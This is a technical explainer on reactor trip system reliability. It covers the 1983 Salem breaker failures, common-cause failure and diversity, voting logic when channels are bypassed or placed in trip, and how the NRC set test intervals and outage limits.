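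On February 22, Unit 1 was at 20 percent power during startup when it lost an electrical bus. That disabled the feedwater controls, and the water level in the steam generators fell to the trip setpoint. Neither breaker opened. The operators had already decided to shut the reactor down, and they tripped it by hand about three seconds later. Because the manual trip followed so closely, nobody noticed that the automatic trip had failed.

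Three days later the plant was starting up again, at 12 percent power, when low water in the steam generators triggered another trip signal. Both breakers stayed closed again. This time the operators checked the instruments before acting on the alarms, so 25 seconds passed before they tripped the reactor by hand. They took about half an hour to recognize that the protection system had failed. On February 26, after questions from NRC inspectors, the owner re-examined the computer printout from February 22 and found the first failure.

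The manual switch worked because it also energized the shunt trip coil. Dircks concludes that the undervoltage attachments had worn excessively, mainly because of poor lubrication and maintenance. Dust, nicked surfaces and more frequent use than the designers intended probably contributed. Both breakers had the same design, surroundings and history of neglect, so any of these causes could affect both.

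The numbers available at the time roughly show how far off the assumption of independence was. Eide and colleagues cite a failure chance of 4 × 10⁻³ for a Westinghouse trip breaker, based on data through 1982. At that rate, two independent breakers would fail together on 1.6 demands in 100,000, but an NRC paper from 1983 put the chance of a shared failure at 20 in 100,000 for breakers without an automatic shunt trip.

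The low power levels and the quick manual trips kept Salem from harm. NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, a later risk analysis, estimated the chance of core damage at about one in 430 for each event. It assumed a one-in-ten chance that operators would fail to trip a reactor in that situation.

### Backups outside the trip system

After Salem, the NRC made the automatic shunt trip mandatory at Westinghouse and Babcock & Wilcox plants. The NRC's *Issue 75* lists the follow-up actions, including a requirement that owners analyze every unscheduled shutdown before restarting. A proper analysis on February 22 would have caught the first failure before the second could happen.

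A further rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events* (June 1984), covers failure of the whole trip system. An anticipated transient without scram is an upset that designers expect during a plant's life, followed by a failure of the trip system. The rule requires every pressurized water reactor to have equipment, separate and different from the trip system, that starts the auxiliary feedwater pumps and trips the turbine when such an event occurs.

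This equipment limits the damage without inserting the control rods. Tripping the turbine stops it from drawing steam, so the steam generators keep their remaining water longer, and the auxiliary pumps replace what boils away. In the analysis that Dircks describes for Salem, a turbine trip within about a minute and a half of losing feedwater keeps the reactor's pressure within design limits even if the reactor does not trip.

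The rule also requires a second, different scram system at Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox plants, but not at Westinghouse plants. Boiling water reactors must have another way to release the air that holds their scram valves shut, a system to pump neutron-absorbing boron into the vessel, and an automatic trip of the recirculation pumps, which reduces power.

The Code of Federal Regulations requires this backup equipment to be independent of the trip system only from the sensor output onward. The backup and the trip system may therefore share sensors, and a fault that makes those sensors read incorrectly could disable both.

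### Defenses against shared failures

Separate rooms, cables and power supplies protect redundant channels from a local fire, a flood or the loss of one electrical bus. They do little against a manufacturing defect or a bad maintenance procedure that affects every channel. The Salem breakers were electrically separate but still failed together.

Criterion 22 of the General Design Criteria covers both kinds of cause. It requires that the effects of natural events, accidents, normal operation, maintenance and testing on redundant channels do not defeat the protection function, unless the designer can justify the design on some other basis. It also requires designers to use diversity as far as is practical, for example by measuring different quantities or using parts that work on different principles.

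Measuring different quantities makes one wrong assumption less likely to defeat every trip, but the measurements are rarely completely separate. Eide and colleagues found five shared events that involved the signal-processing modules for more than one measurement.

The undervoltage and shunt coils on a trip breaker are an example of different equipment, since they work in opposite ways. The chance that both undervoltage coils fail from a shared cause is about 9.7 × 10⁻⁶, and for both shunt coils it is about 2.1 × 10⁻⁵. If those two events were independent, the chance of all four coils failing together would be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per demand. The estimate for the breakers' mechanical and electrical parts, which both types of coil depend on, is 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. That is thousands of times higher, so almost all the remaining breaker risk is in these shared parts.

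A manual trip is also valuable because the operator's signal does not pass through the driver cards. Operator action reduces the Westinghouse system's estimated unavailability by about 75 percent. The calculation assumes that operators have a 1 percent chance of failing to act if the control room shows the trip signals, and a 50 percent chance if most of those signals are missing. Failed channels can deprive both the operators and the logic of trip signals, so manual action only halves the channels' contribution to unavailability, while it cuts the logic trains' contribution by a factor of 100.

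The benefit of manual action also depends on the design. In the Combustion Engineering study, it lowered the unavailability by 78 percent in one group of plants but by only 13 percent in another, which used contactors instead of trip breakers.

### Separately written programs can fail together

The problem is harder in digital protection systems because every copy of a program contains the same mistakes. If four channels run the same software and receive nearly the same readings, a mistake that blocks a trip in one will probably block it in all four. Some computer scientists proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write different programs to the same specification and the system takes a majority vote of their outputs. Its reliability would be easy to calculate if the programs failed independently.

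John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs without discussing their work with one another. Each program examined simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a possible missile. A program had to pass 200 randomly generated test cases to enter the experiment.

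Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million further cases and compared the answers with those of a separate program that had already been extensively tested. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But in 1,255 cases at least two programs failed together, about ten times as many as would be expected if the programs failed independently, and a statistical test decisively rejected independence. In two of those cases, eight programs failed together.

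Some of the programmers made different mistakes that made their programs fail on the same awkward inputs, such as unusual arrangements of three points. Certain parts of the problem were harder than others, and people working alone tended to make mistakes in the same parts.

Voting still helped. On average, a single program failed on about 700 cases in a million. Across all possible groups of three, a majority vote failed on about 37 in a million, a 19-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the 2oo3 formula would give about 1.5 in a million, an improvement of more than 400-fold.

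Algirdas Avižienis, a pioneer of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and his colleagues argued that the experiment lacked the disciplined specification, development and testing that the approach requires, so the students' programs were a poor guide to what professional teams could achieve. Knight and Leveson replied in detail in 1990. They wrote that they had not claimed different programs were useless, only that engineers could not assume that the programs failed independently when calculating reliability.

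The critics are right that one exercise with students can't establish how often professional reactor software would fail together. But anyone who wants to multiply the failure chances must first show that the failures are independent, and better development methods do not by themselves make the hard parts of a problem equally easy for every team.

### Estimates for digital systems

The Westinghouse study includes an early digital design, Eagle-21, which replaces the analog signal processing in each of the four channels with a computer module. Eide and colleagues estimate that shared failures of at least three modules block a trip on 1.5 demands in ten million. The whole system's unavailability is 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, only slightly better than the analog version's 2.2 × 10⁻⁵, because both use the same driver cards and breakers.

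The low figure depends on how quickly staff learn of a fault. The modules check themselves continuously, and all the failures in the records set off an alarm, so staff repaired them within hours. Most of the eleven failures came from a timing problem in a clock chip, which was fixed by switching to another manufacturer's chip. But a software error that didn't affect the module until a real demand might never set off an alarm. The study also treats each module as a single component, which Eide and colleagues call very simplistic.

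More recently, Han Bao and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory tried to include such mistakes in *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-Significant Safety-Related Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (2023). They describe a method for finding ways that redundant digital parts could fail together, then estimating the probability of those failures and their effect on the plant.

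A mistake common to all four divisions adds its full probability to the system's unavailability, whatever the voting rule, and it is difficult to show that this probability is low. To show with 95 percent confidence that it is below 10⁻⁵, a developer would need about 300,000 realistic test demands without a failure. After every software change, the developer would have to reconsider whether the earlier tests still counted.

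The NRC therefore doesn't rely on a number alone. Its 1993 policy required designers to assume that a software fault could disable all the redundant channels, analyze the consequences and, where necessary, provide a different means of protection. In 2022 NRC staff proposed a more flexible version in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems*, and the Commission approved it with changes in May 2023.

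Designers must still find and address these shared failures. They may now use risk estimates to decide how much protection each one needs, and may rely on measures other than diversity if they can justify doing so. The policy still requires independent displays and manual controls in the main control room for the most important safety functions, although an applicant may propose another approach that is equally safe.

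## Whether to bypass the tested channel or place it in trip

Staff who test channel A of a 2oo4 function feed it artificial signals, so its vote does not reflect plant conditions until they finish. They have to set that vote before the test starts.

Bypassing the channel leaves a 2oo3 vote, which tolerates one stuck channel or one false signal. Placing the channel in trip leaves a one-out-of-three (1oo3) vote, which tolerates two stuck channels but no false signals.

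### The odds while one channel is out

We can calculate how much protection is lost with each choice by using the earlier values of *q* = 0.01, *λ* = 0.1 false signals a year per channel and *τ* = 24 hours. The 2oo4 and 2oo3 formulas are unchanged. A 1oo3 vote misses a trip only if all three channels fail, which has a probability of *q*³. Under 1oo3, any false signal shuts the plant down, so false shutdowns occur at a rate of 3*λ*. The fourth column adds shared failures, using the beta factor of 5 percent.

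| Channel A | Vote | Missed trips per demand, independent failures | Missed trips per demand, *β* = 5% | Spurious trips per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In service | 2oo4 | 3.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.03 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Bypassed | 2oo3 | 2.98 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.69 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| In trip | 1oo3 | 1.00 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.01 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.3 |

If failures are independent, bypassing channel A makes a missed trip 75 times as likely and halves the rate of spurious trips. Placing A in trip cuts the chance of a missed trip to a quarter but makes spurious trips about 900 times as frequent.

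With shared failures included, bypass raises the chance of a missed trip by only about 53 percent, because a fault that disables all the channels prevents a trip under any voting rule. The spurious trip rate in the last row doesn't change, since one false signal is enough to cause a trip.

### Averaging over the year

These odds apply only while a channel is out. If staff test each of the four channels for four hours every quarter, one channel is out for 16 of about 2,190 hours, or 0.73 percent of the time.

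If staff test in bypass, the average chance of a missed trip with independent failures is

0.9927 × (3.97 × 10⁻⁶) + 0.0073 × (2.98 × 10⁻⁴) = 6.12 × 10⁻⁶.

This is 54 percent higher than with all four channels always in service. With a 5 percent beta factor, the same calculation gives

0.9927 × (5.034 × 10⁻⁴) + 0.0073 × (7.690 × 10⁻⁴) = 5.053 × 10⁻⁴,

an increase of only about 0.4 percent.

If staff test in trip, the average rate of spurious trips is

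0.9927 × (3.3 × 10⁻⁴) + 0.0073 × 0.3 = 2.5 × 10⁻³ a year.

With testing in trip, the function shuts the plant down needlessly about once in 400 years instead of once in 3,000. A plant with a dozen such functions would have a needless shutdown about every 33 years. Testing in trip reduces the average probability of a missed trip by only about half a percent if failures are independent, and by less than a hundredth of a percent with the beta factor.

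The Westinghouse records suggest that bypass has a similarly small effect. Eide and colleagues estimate that the channels contribute 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ of the system's total unavailability of 2.2 × 10⁻⁵. Their estimate for shared bistable failures rises 3.5-fold when one channel is bypassed. If the channels' entire contribution rose by that factor for 0.73 percent of the time, the system's average unavailability would increase by roughly 0.4 percent.

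### Which inputs reverse the preference

Choosing between the two methods requires comparing a missed trip with a spurious one. Let *D* be the number of demands per year and *H* be how many times worse a missed trip is than a spurious one.

For each year that a channel spends out of service, bypass causes about 3*q*²*D* more missed trips than placing the channel in trip. Placing it in trip causes about 3*λ* more spurious trips. Bypass does less harm when 3*q*²*DH* is smaller than 3*λ*, or

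*DH* < *λ*/*q*².

With the example values, the limit is 0.1/0.0001, or 1,000. If the plant has one demand a year, bypass is better only when a missed trip is less than 1,000 times as harmful as a spurious one.

This comparison doesn't depend on the length of the test or on *τ*. Testing for twice as long doubles the extra harm from either choice, so the preference stays the same. The limit is most sensitive to *q*, because *q* is squared. If channels fail three times as often, the limit falls from 1,000 to about 110.

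Faults that disable every channel hardly affect the limit, because they block the trip whether A is bypassed or in trip. Faults that disable only some channels affect it more. In the invented records used earlier for the alpha factors, three events out of 100 disabled two channels, one disabled three and one disabled all four. Half of the two-channel failures will be among the three channels still voting, where they block a 2oo3 vote. A 1oo3 vote fails only when all three are lost. The chance of a missed trip is then about 1.5 × 10⁻³ in bypass and 5 × 10⁻⁴ in trip, and the limit on *DH* falls to about 280.

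### The Babcock & Wilcox calculation

Babcock & Wilcox, a third American manufacturer, made reactors with four protection channels and a built-in bypass. The owners' group for these reactors made this comparison with plant data in a dispute with the NRC. The NRC had agreed to less frequent channel tests, but only if plant staff placed a failed channel in trip after a limited time in bypass. Several plants already had permission to leave one channel bypassed indefinitely, and the owners wanted to keep that permission. Plant staff cannot replace some sensors while the reactor coolant is under pressure, so they may have to leave a failed one in place until the next shutdown.

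Enzinna, Levinson and Swanson (1989), in *Justification for Increasing the Reactor Trip System On-Line Test Intervals*, measured spurious trips and missed trips by their contribution to core melt, using weights from a risk study of the Oconee plant in South Carolina. They gave each spurious trip a 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ chance of leading to core melt. For missed trips, they multiplied the chance of failure per demand by 0.2 a year, which in effect combines the number of demands a year with the chance that a missed trip melts the core.

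Dividing the second weight by the first gives a *DH* of about 540,000, far above the limit of 1,000. If a single function with the example values were the reactor's only automatic protection, staff should place the channel in trip. Bypass would be safer only if each channel failed on fewer than one demand in 2,300, or sent about one false signal a week.

However, bypass becomes the safer choice for this function if the reactor's other trip functions catch all but about one in 500 of the demands it misses.

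Enzinna and colleagues modeled the whole trip system at two plant types, for a long period with one failed channel:

| Measure | Failed channel bypassed | Failed channel in trip |
|---|---|---|
| Missed trips per demand, Davis-Besse type | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 9 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Missed trips per demand, Oconee type | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Spurious trips per reactor-year | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| Core melts per reactor-year, Davis-Besse type | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
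| Core melts per reactor-year, Oconee type | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁷ |

Bypass makes no visible difference to missed trips at Oconee because breaker failures cause most of them. Both types also benefit from a "global" vote, in which a high-pressure signal in one channel and a high-temperature signal in another count as two votes. The reactor can therefore trip even if no single measurement has two working channels, but two unrelated false signals could also cause a spurious trip.

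About half of the increase in spurious trips comes from single-channel trips that the voting logic would normally keep from tripping the reactor. The owners found five of these in roughly 22 reactor-years at four reactors, or 0.23 a year. The other half, 0.21 a year, comes from extra switching during weekly tests of the breakers and their logic. Each test creates a partial trip, so if a failed channel is already in trip, staff must switch it to bypass before the test and back to trip afterward. Leaving the channel bypassed avoids those steps.

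The spurious-trip figures are rough because they rest on only five events. The 0.23 also includes false signals from all four channels, although only three could trip the reactor, so about 0.17 would be fairer. The handling figure assumes that errors rise in proportion to how often staff operate the switches. But either the spurious-trip figures or the handling figure alone would be enough to favor bypass at both plant types.

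The result depends much more on how little bypass affects missed trips. With these weights, placing the channel in trip becomes preferable if bypass raises the system's chance of a missed trip by more than about 8 × 10⁻⁷ compared with trip. The modeled difference at Davis-Besse is one-fortieth of that threshold. Eide and colleagues estimate an increase of 3 × 10⁻⁵ for bistable failures in a single Westinghouse function, nearly 40 times the threshold. The owners' case therefore relies on several different measurements being able to trip the reactor, as their model includes. A plant with less overlap could not assume this.

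The NRC's reviewers had also raised a legal objection, refusing unlimited bypass because the system had "never been reviewed as a three channel system". Enzinna and colleagues replied that it was a four-channel system with bypass and that the agency had approved it as one. The operator of Arkansas Nuclear One had told the NRC that the three channels remaining during a bypass fully met the IEEE-279 standard, and in 1973 the agency found the system acceptable, including its bypasses.

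That precedent shows that the NRC had accepted the bypass feature, but it doesn't settle how long a plant may rely on three channels. A plant can do without the fourth channel if a 2oo3 vote meets every requirement by itself, but not for long if the safety analysis relies on that channel, as it does for Westinghouse functions that share a sensor with the controls.

### When a second channel is out

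Sometimes staff have to test one channel while another is already broken. Suppose A has failed and B is due for a test, so only C and D can respond to the plant. There are three ways to set the votes of A and B:

| Votes of A and B | Vote between C and D | Missed trips per demand | Spurious trips per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bypassed | 2oo2 | 1.99 × 10⁻² | 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| One bypassed, one in trip | 1oo2 | 1.00 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.2 |
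| Both in trip | None | None | The reactor trips at once |

With A and B both bypassed, C and D must both vote to trip, and the function misses about one demand in 50. Placing both A and B in trip supplies the two votes needed and shuts the reactor down immediately.

Bypassing one of channels A and B and placing the other in trip leaves C and D as a 1oo2 vote, so either can trip the reactor alone. A missed trip is then about 200 times less likely than with A and B both bypassed. A false signal from either C or D would also trip the reactor, but the chance of a spurious trip during a four-hour test is only 0.2 × 4/8,760, or about one in 11,000.

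Either the failed channel or the tested channel can be placed in trip and the other in bypass, because the odds are the same both ways. This combination works less well with three channels because it leaves only one working channel, which can miss a trip or cause one by itself.

When Babcock & Wilcox plants test a channel while another is inoperable, they bypass one of the two and trip the other, because their interlocks prevent a double bypass and a double trip would shut the reactor down. If the test shows that the second channel has also failed, the operating rules require a shutdown.

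Combustion Engineering plants may continue operating for a limited time with two failed channels, as long as one is bypassed and the other is in trip. The NRC explains that with one channel bypassed, the vote is nominally 2oo3, but the second failed channel may have turned it into 2oo2, which the safety analysis does not allow for. Placing that channel in trip makes the vote 1oo2. An undetected second failure is more dangerous because nobody knows to place the channel in trip.

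### Votes that change as channels are bypassed

The logic can also lower the number of votes it requires. *Power supply with nuclear reactor*, a Westinghouse patent, describes a system with a computer in each of four channels. Each computer receives each sensor's status (normal, past its limit or bypassed), directly from its own channel and through optical fibers from the other three.

The reactor trips when two of the four sensors for a measurement signal a trip (2oo4). Bypassing one sensor changes the vote to 2oo3, and bypassing a second changes it to 1oo2. With two or fewer sensors in service, the required number of trip signals is one less than the number of sensors, so a third bypass reduces it to zero and the reactor trips automatically.

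With the example values, the chance of a missed trip rises from 3.97 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.98 × 10⁻⁴ after the first bypass, then falls to 1.00 × 10⁻⁴ after the second. One vote is then enough to trip the reactor, which makes missed trips less likely but raises the rate of spurious trips from about one every 6,100 years to one every five years.

The patent also covers bypasses of whole channels and shows how breaker controls can carry out such a vote. Each channel opens its own pair of breakers, and the reactor trips when any two pairs open. Bypassing channel I holds its breakers closed, so two of the other three pairs must open to trip the reactor. If someone then bypasses channel II as well, its breakers open immediately. The reactor keeps running, but it will trip if one more pair opens. The controls thus produce the mixed state, with one channel bypassed and the other in trip, without relying on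 staff to choose the settings correctly.

This only works if each channel receives the bypass status of the others. If channel II didn't receive the signal that channel I was bypassed, a second bypass would hold both sets of breakers closed and leave a 2oo2 vote. The design therefore uses separate circuits to bypass a channel and to report the bypass, so that one fault can't both cause a bypass and block the report of it.

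Other designs allow a smaller range of changes. *Digital System Reliability Test for the Evaluation of Safety Critical Software*, by Shin, Nam and colleagues, describes a Korean digital system that changes from 2oo4 to 2oo3 when staff bypass a channel at its test panel. The *STP 3 & 4 Final Safety Analysis Report*, for two boiling water reactors planned at the South Texas site, describes the same change when operators bypass one division's trip logic. Once one bypass is in place, interlocks block any other, so the vote never changes to 1oo2.

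The BWRX-300, a small boiling water reactor, has three divisions and a 2oo3 vote in its main protection system. According to GE Hitachi's *BWRX-300 UK Generic Design Assessment (GDA) Chapter 7* (2025), bypassing one division leaves a 2oo2 vote. Operators can instead place a whole division or a single sensor in trip, so the system still tolerates a single failure to respond.

In the functions that fail safe, the BWRX-300's logic also counts a failed sensor or a lost communication link as a vote for a trip. Only a deliberate bypass removes a division's vote. A detected fault therefore automatically moves the system toward its safe state, but a second fault is then enough to shut the reactor down.

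### How Westinghouse and Combustion Engineering plants chose

Westinghouse plants traditionally tested most channels in trip. *Bypass Test Instrumentation for Byron and Braidwood Units 1 and 2* (Morgan, 2011) describes that practice at two Illinois plants and the equipment that replaced it. The exceptions to the old practice were the 1oo2 neutron flux functions, where placing one channel in trip would have shut the reactor down, and the signal that starts the containment spray.

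The owners of Westinghouse plants asked to change the practice in 1983. The NRC's *Issue 112* lists their requests for routine testing in bypass, longer test intervals and longer outage times. The agency judged that the changes together would leave core-melt risk essentially unchanged. For tests while another channel was inoperable, the owners proposed leaving the failed channel in trip and bypassing the tested one, which is the mixture that gives 1oo2 voting.

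In 1985 the NRC accepted the changes to the trip system on the condition that staff did not bypass channels with temporary jumper wires or disconnected leads. A plant therefore needed permanent bypass equipment before it could use the new method. Miller (1996), in *Bypass Test Instrumentation for Comanche Peak Units 1 and 2*, describes such equipment for a plant in Texas, and Byron and Braidwood followed about fifteen years later.

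Miller and Morgan give the same main reason for the change. With one channel in trip, a second trip caused by human error, a brief disturbance or a failed channel shuts the reactor down. Morgan adds that preventing these shutdowns avoids unnecessary demands on the protection system and the plant upsets that follow a trip.

According to Curtiss-Wright's *Reactor Protection System (RPS) Testing* (2023), a sales sheet for bypass equipment, many plants now test in bypass, but some still test in trip.

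Combustion Engineering's standard rules initially let staff either bypass a single inoperable channel or place it in trip, but they favor bypass. The NRC calls bypass "preferable" because, with the channel in trip, one more random failure could cause a spurious trip. Each measurement has its own bypass, so staff can bypass pressure in channel A and steam generator level in channel B at the same time. An interlock prevents them from bypassing the same measurement in two channels.

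If staff can't repair the channel within the time allowed, the rules require them to place it in trip, even though the NRC calls bypass preferable. The formula for *DH* does not justify switching after a set time, because the preference doesn't depend on how long the channel is out. The NRC explains that a second random failure is unlikely within the allowed period. For some plants, it adds that a common-cause failure of "dependent channels" cannot prevent a trip with a 1oo3 vote.

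That holds if the shared fault leaves at least one of the three channels working. A plant that cannot show its channels are independent therefore has a good reason to prefer trip over a long bypass.

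## Setting how often to test and how long a channel may be out

A plant's operating rules set how often staff must test each channel and how long they may leave it out of service after finding a fault. Both affect *q*, the chance that a channel fails to respond to a demand. The earlier examples fixed *q* at 0.01.

### The cost of waiting and the cost of testing

Staff usually find a stuck channel only when they next test it. If faults are equally likely at any moment, a fault waits on average for half a test interval. Let *f* be the number of hidden faults a channel develops in a year and *T* the interval in years. The channel's average unavailability is then about

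*q* ≈ *fT*/2.

With quarterly tests and 0.08 hidden faults a year (one every twelve and a half years), *q* is 0.08 × 0.25/2, or 0.01.

This approximation assumes that the fault rate is constant, that every test finds every hidden fault, that repairs are quick and that *fT* is well below 1. The exact expression for a constant fault rate is 1 − (1 − e^(−*fT*))/(*fT*), which gives 0.00993 here. The approximation also assumes that every fault develops while the channel waits. Some faults arise only when an idle part has to move, and more frequent tests may not prevent those. Nguyen and Kitzmiller (2016), in *Technical Specification Surveillance Requirement Frequency Improvements in Nuclear Power Plants*, note that analysts most often assume the whole failure probability depends on time. If some of it does not, they overestimate the harm from a longer test interval.

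If staff bypass the channel for a time *t* at each test, testing puts it out of service for a further fraction *t*/*T* of the year. The table uses the same fault rate and a four-hour test.

| Test interval | Hidden faults, *fT*/2 | Time under test, *t*/*T* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.0008 | 0.0238 | 0.0246 |
| 1 month | 0.0033 | 0.0055 | 0.0088 |
| 3 months | 0.0100 | 0.0018 | 0.0118 |
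| 6 months | 0.0200 | 0.0009 | 0.0209 |
| 18 months | 0.0600 | 0.0003 | 0.0603 |

The total is lowest when *T* equals √(2*t*/*f*), which is about 39 days with these values. Testing the channel weekly would leave it unavailable more of the time than testing it twice a year.

If a technician leaves a channel disabled after a test, it probably stays disabled until the next one. Testing half as often halves the number of these mistakes but doubles how long each one lasts, so the channel is disabled by mistake for the same share of the time on average. Other mistakes trip the reactor immediately, and testing less often does reduce how often that happens.

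The table covers one channel by itself. In a 2oo4 function, the other three channels keep voting during a test, and staff know which channel is out. Hidden faults are more dangerous because several channels can have them at once.

### Tripling the interval

If a plant moves from monthly to quarterly tests, each channel's *q* rises from 0.0033 to 0.01. The chance of a missed trip from independent failures is close to 4*q*³, so it rises by a factor of about 27. Shared failures contribute *βq*, which triples.

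| Assumption | Missed trips per demand, monthly tests | Missed trips per demand, quarterly tests | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures, all channels in service | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 27-fold |
| Independent failures, with four-hour tests in bypass | 8.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 7-fold |
| *β* = 5%, all channels in service | 1.67 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.03 × 10⁻⁴ | 3-fold |
| *β* = 5%, with four-hour tests in bypass | 1.67 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.05 × 10⁻⁴ | 3-fold |

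These figures come from putting the average *q* into the voting formulas. Testing all four channels together would raise both values in the first row but leave their ratio the same.

The 27-fold increase starts from a tiny number. When shared failures are included, the increase is only threefold, but it is nearly 90 times larger in absolute terms. An analyst who left out shared failures would therefore overstate the relative effect of the longer interval and greatly understate the added risk.

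Staggering the tests helps staff find shared failures sooner. If they test one channel about every three weeks, instead of all four on the same day each quarter, the next test of any channel will reveal a fault that disables all four. Such a fault goes undetected for about a week and a half on average, instead of six and a half weeks, provided that staff who find one stuck channel promptly check the others.

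### The Westinghouse proposal of 1983

When the Westinghouse owners asked in February 1983 for permission to test in bypass, they also asked for this tripling. Their report is known by its number, WCAP-10271. They argued that staff spent a great deal of time on tests that such reliable equipment might not need. The version that the NRC assessed, which the owners had modified after the Salem breaker failures, made four changes:

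- Staff would test each channel every three months instead of every month.
- An inoperable channel could stay untripped for six hours instead of one.
- The bypass allowed for testing another channel in the same function would last up to four hours instead of two.
- Staff would routinely test channels in bypass instead of in trip.

The NRC took its estimates of the combined effect from the owners' report:

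| Measure | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Unavailability of the trip system | Up 4 × 10⁻⁷ per demand |
| Core melt from missed trips | Up 5 × 10⁻⁸ per reactor-year |
| Core melt from needless trips | Down 7 × 10⁻⁸ per reactor-year |
| Core melt overall | Down 2 × 10⁻⁸ per reactor-year |

The increase in unavailability is small, about 2 percent of the total that Eide and colleagues later estimated for the whole system. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a weight of 0.125 a year for missed trips, not far from the 0.2 that Enzinna and colleagues used for Babcock & Wilcox plants. If a needless trip also carried the risk that Enzinna and colleagues assigned to it, the third figure would correspond to about one fewer needless trip every five years.

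The net benefit is the difference between two small numbers, and it would disappear if the increase from missed trips were 40 percent higher than estimated.

The figures also don't isolate the effect of testing in bypass. Longer intervals between tests and longer outages both increase the chance of a missed trip, while fewer tests and testing in bypass both reduce needless trips. The owners' estimates combine all four changes, so the net fall of 2 × 10⁻⁸ is not evidence that testing in bypass is safer than testing in trip.

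The saving in labor was much clearer. Channel testing took 3,120 working hours per reactor each year, and quarterly tests would save about two-thirds of that. The NRC estimated this saving at $160 million for 61 reactors over an average remaining life of 26 years.

Sources date the approval to both 1985 and 1986. The NRC's acceptance letter for the trip system is dated February 21, 1985. Sniezek (1989) reports in an internal memo, *Waiver of CRGR Review of Topical Reports WCAP-10271 Supplement 2*, that the staff also accepted longer intervals between tests and longer channel outages for the signals that start emergency equipment.

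### Why a case for more testing ended without a new rule

In 1985 the NRC's staff also raised the opposite concern, that some older plants could test part of the protection system only during refueling shutdowns, about every 18 months. The NRC's *Issue 120* estimates what those plants would gain by testing all their trip-system relays every six months. One option was to give each channel its own bypass switches.

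The calculation used relay data from Arkansas Nuclear One. A relay's unavailability was 7.2 × 10⁻⁴ per demand with tests every six months and 2.2 × 10⁻³ with tests every 18 months. The second figure is almost exactly three times the first, as *fT*/2 predicts, but the match is so close that both figures may come from that formula.

The analysis assumed that a fifth of the relays were on the 18-month schedule. For a pressurized water reactor modeled on Oconee, testing those relays every six months would lower the system's failure probability from 2.96 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ per demand. For a boiling water reactor modeled on Grand Gulf, it would fall from 9.2 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.7 × 10⁻⁷. The NRC estimated that core-melt frequency would drop by 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year, respectively. The change would cost an average of about $300,000 for each of the 42 affected reactors.

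These reductions are roughly 50 times the net change estimated for WCAP-10271, and they favor more testing instead of less. Both results can be right, because going from 18 months to six cuts the longest time a hidden fault can go undetected by a year, while going from three months to one cuts it by only two months and adds many more tests. The core-melt figures in *Issue 120* also leave out needless trips, and avoiding those trips accounted for the whole benefit in the owners' calculation.

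The NRC gave the issue a medium priority and closed it in 1993 with no new requirements. Its published summary does not explain the final decision, but it describes three harms that could offset the benefit: tests at power can interact with other systems in subtle ways, people make mistakes during tests, and each test temporarily reduces redundancy. The estimate included only a rough allowance for the lost redundancy. The agency also assumed that half of the affected plants had no practical way to make the modifications.

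### How a time limit works

The limits for pressurizer pressure at Millstone Unit 3 in Connecticut are a typical example. At least three of the four channels must be operable. If one fails, the reactor may keep running as long as staff place the channel in trip within 72 hours. They may then bypass it for up to 12 hours at a time while they test the others. For containment spray, staff must instead bypass a failed channel within 72 hours, because a needless start would soak equipment.

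Limits are tighter where there is less redundancy. If one of the two trip breakers is inoperable, staff have 24 hours to restore it. If they can't, they have six more hours to shut the reactor down to hot standby.

The risk from one outage is the added core-damage frequency multiplied by the length of the outage. In the earlier example with a beta factor of 5 percent, bypassing one channel raises the chance of a missed trip by 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ per demand. Multiplying this by the Westinghouse owners' weight of 0.125 a year gives an added core-damage frequency of 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ a year. A six-hour outage adds a core-damage probability of 2.3 × 10⁻⁸, and a 72-hour outage adds 2.7 × 10⁻⁷. Both figures are far too high for a real plant because they ignore every other trip function, but the longer outage adds 12 times as much risk whatever values the plant uses.

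### Longer intervals and longer limits

The NRC's *Millstone Power Station, Unit No. 3* (2015) describes two later reports in which the Westinghouse owners asked for further changes: WCAP-14333, which the agency accepted in 1998, and WCAP-15376, which it accepted in 2002.

| Rule for a channel | Before WCAP-10271 | WCAP-10271 | WCAP-14333 | WCAP-15376 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test interval | 1 month | 3 months | 3 months | 6 months |
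| Time an inoperable channel may stay untripped | 1 hour | 6 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Bypass allowed while testing another channel | 2 hours | 4 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |

WCAP-15376 also lengthened the test interval for the logic trains from two months to six, and for the trip breakers from two months to four. By the simple formula, the three reports together allowed a channel fault to stay hidden six times as long.

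Under its guideline for such changes, the NRC considers an increase in core-damage frequency below 10⁻⁶ a year very small. The cumulative increase was below that figure for functions with 2oo4 logic and 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ for those with 2oo3 logic, which still counted as small. The fourth channel therefore gave plants slightly more margin to test less often.

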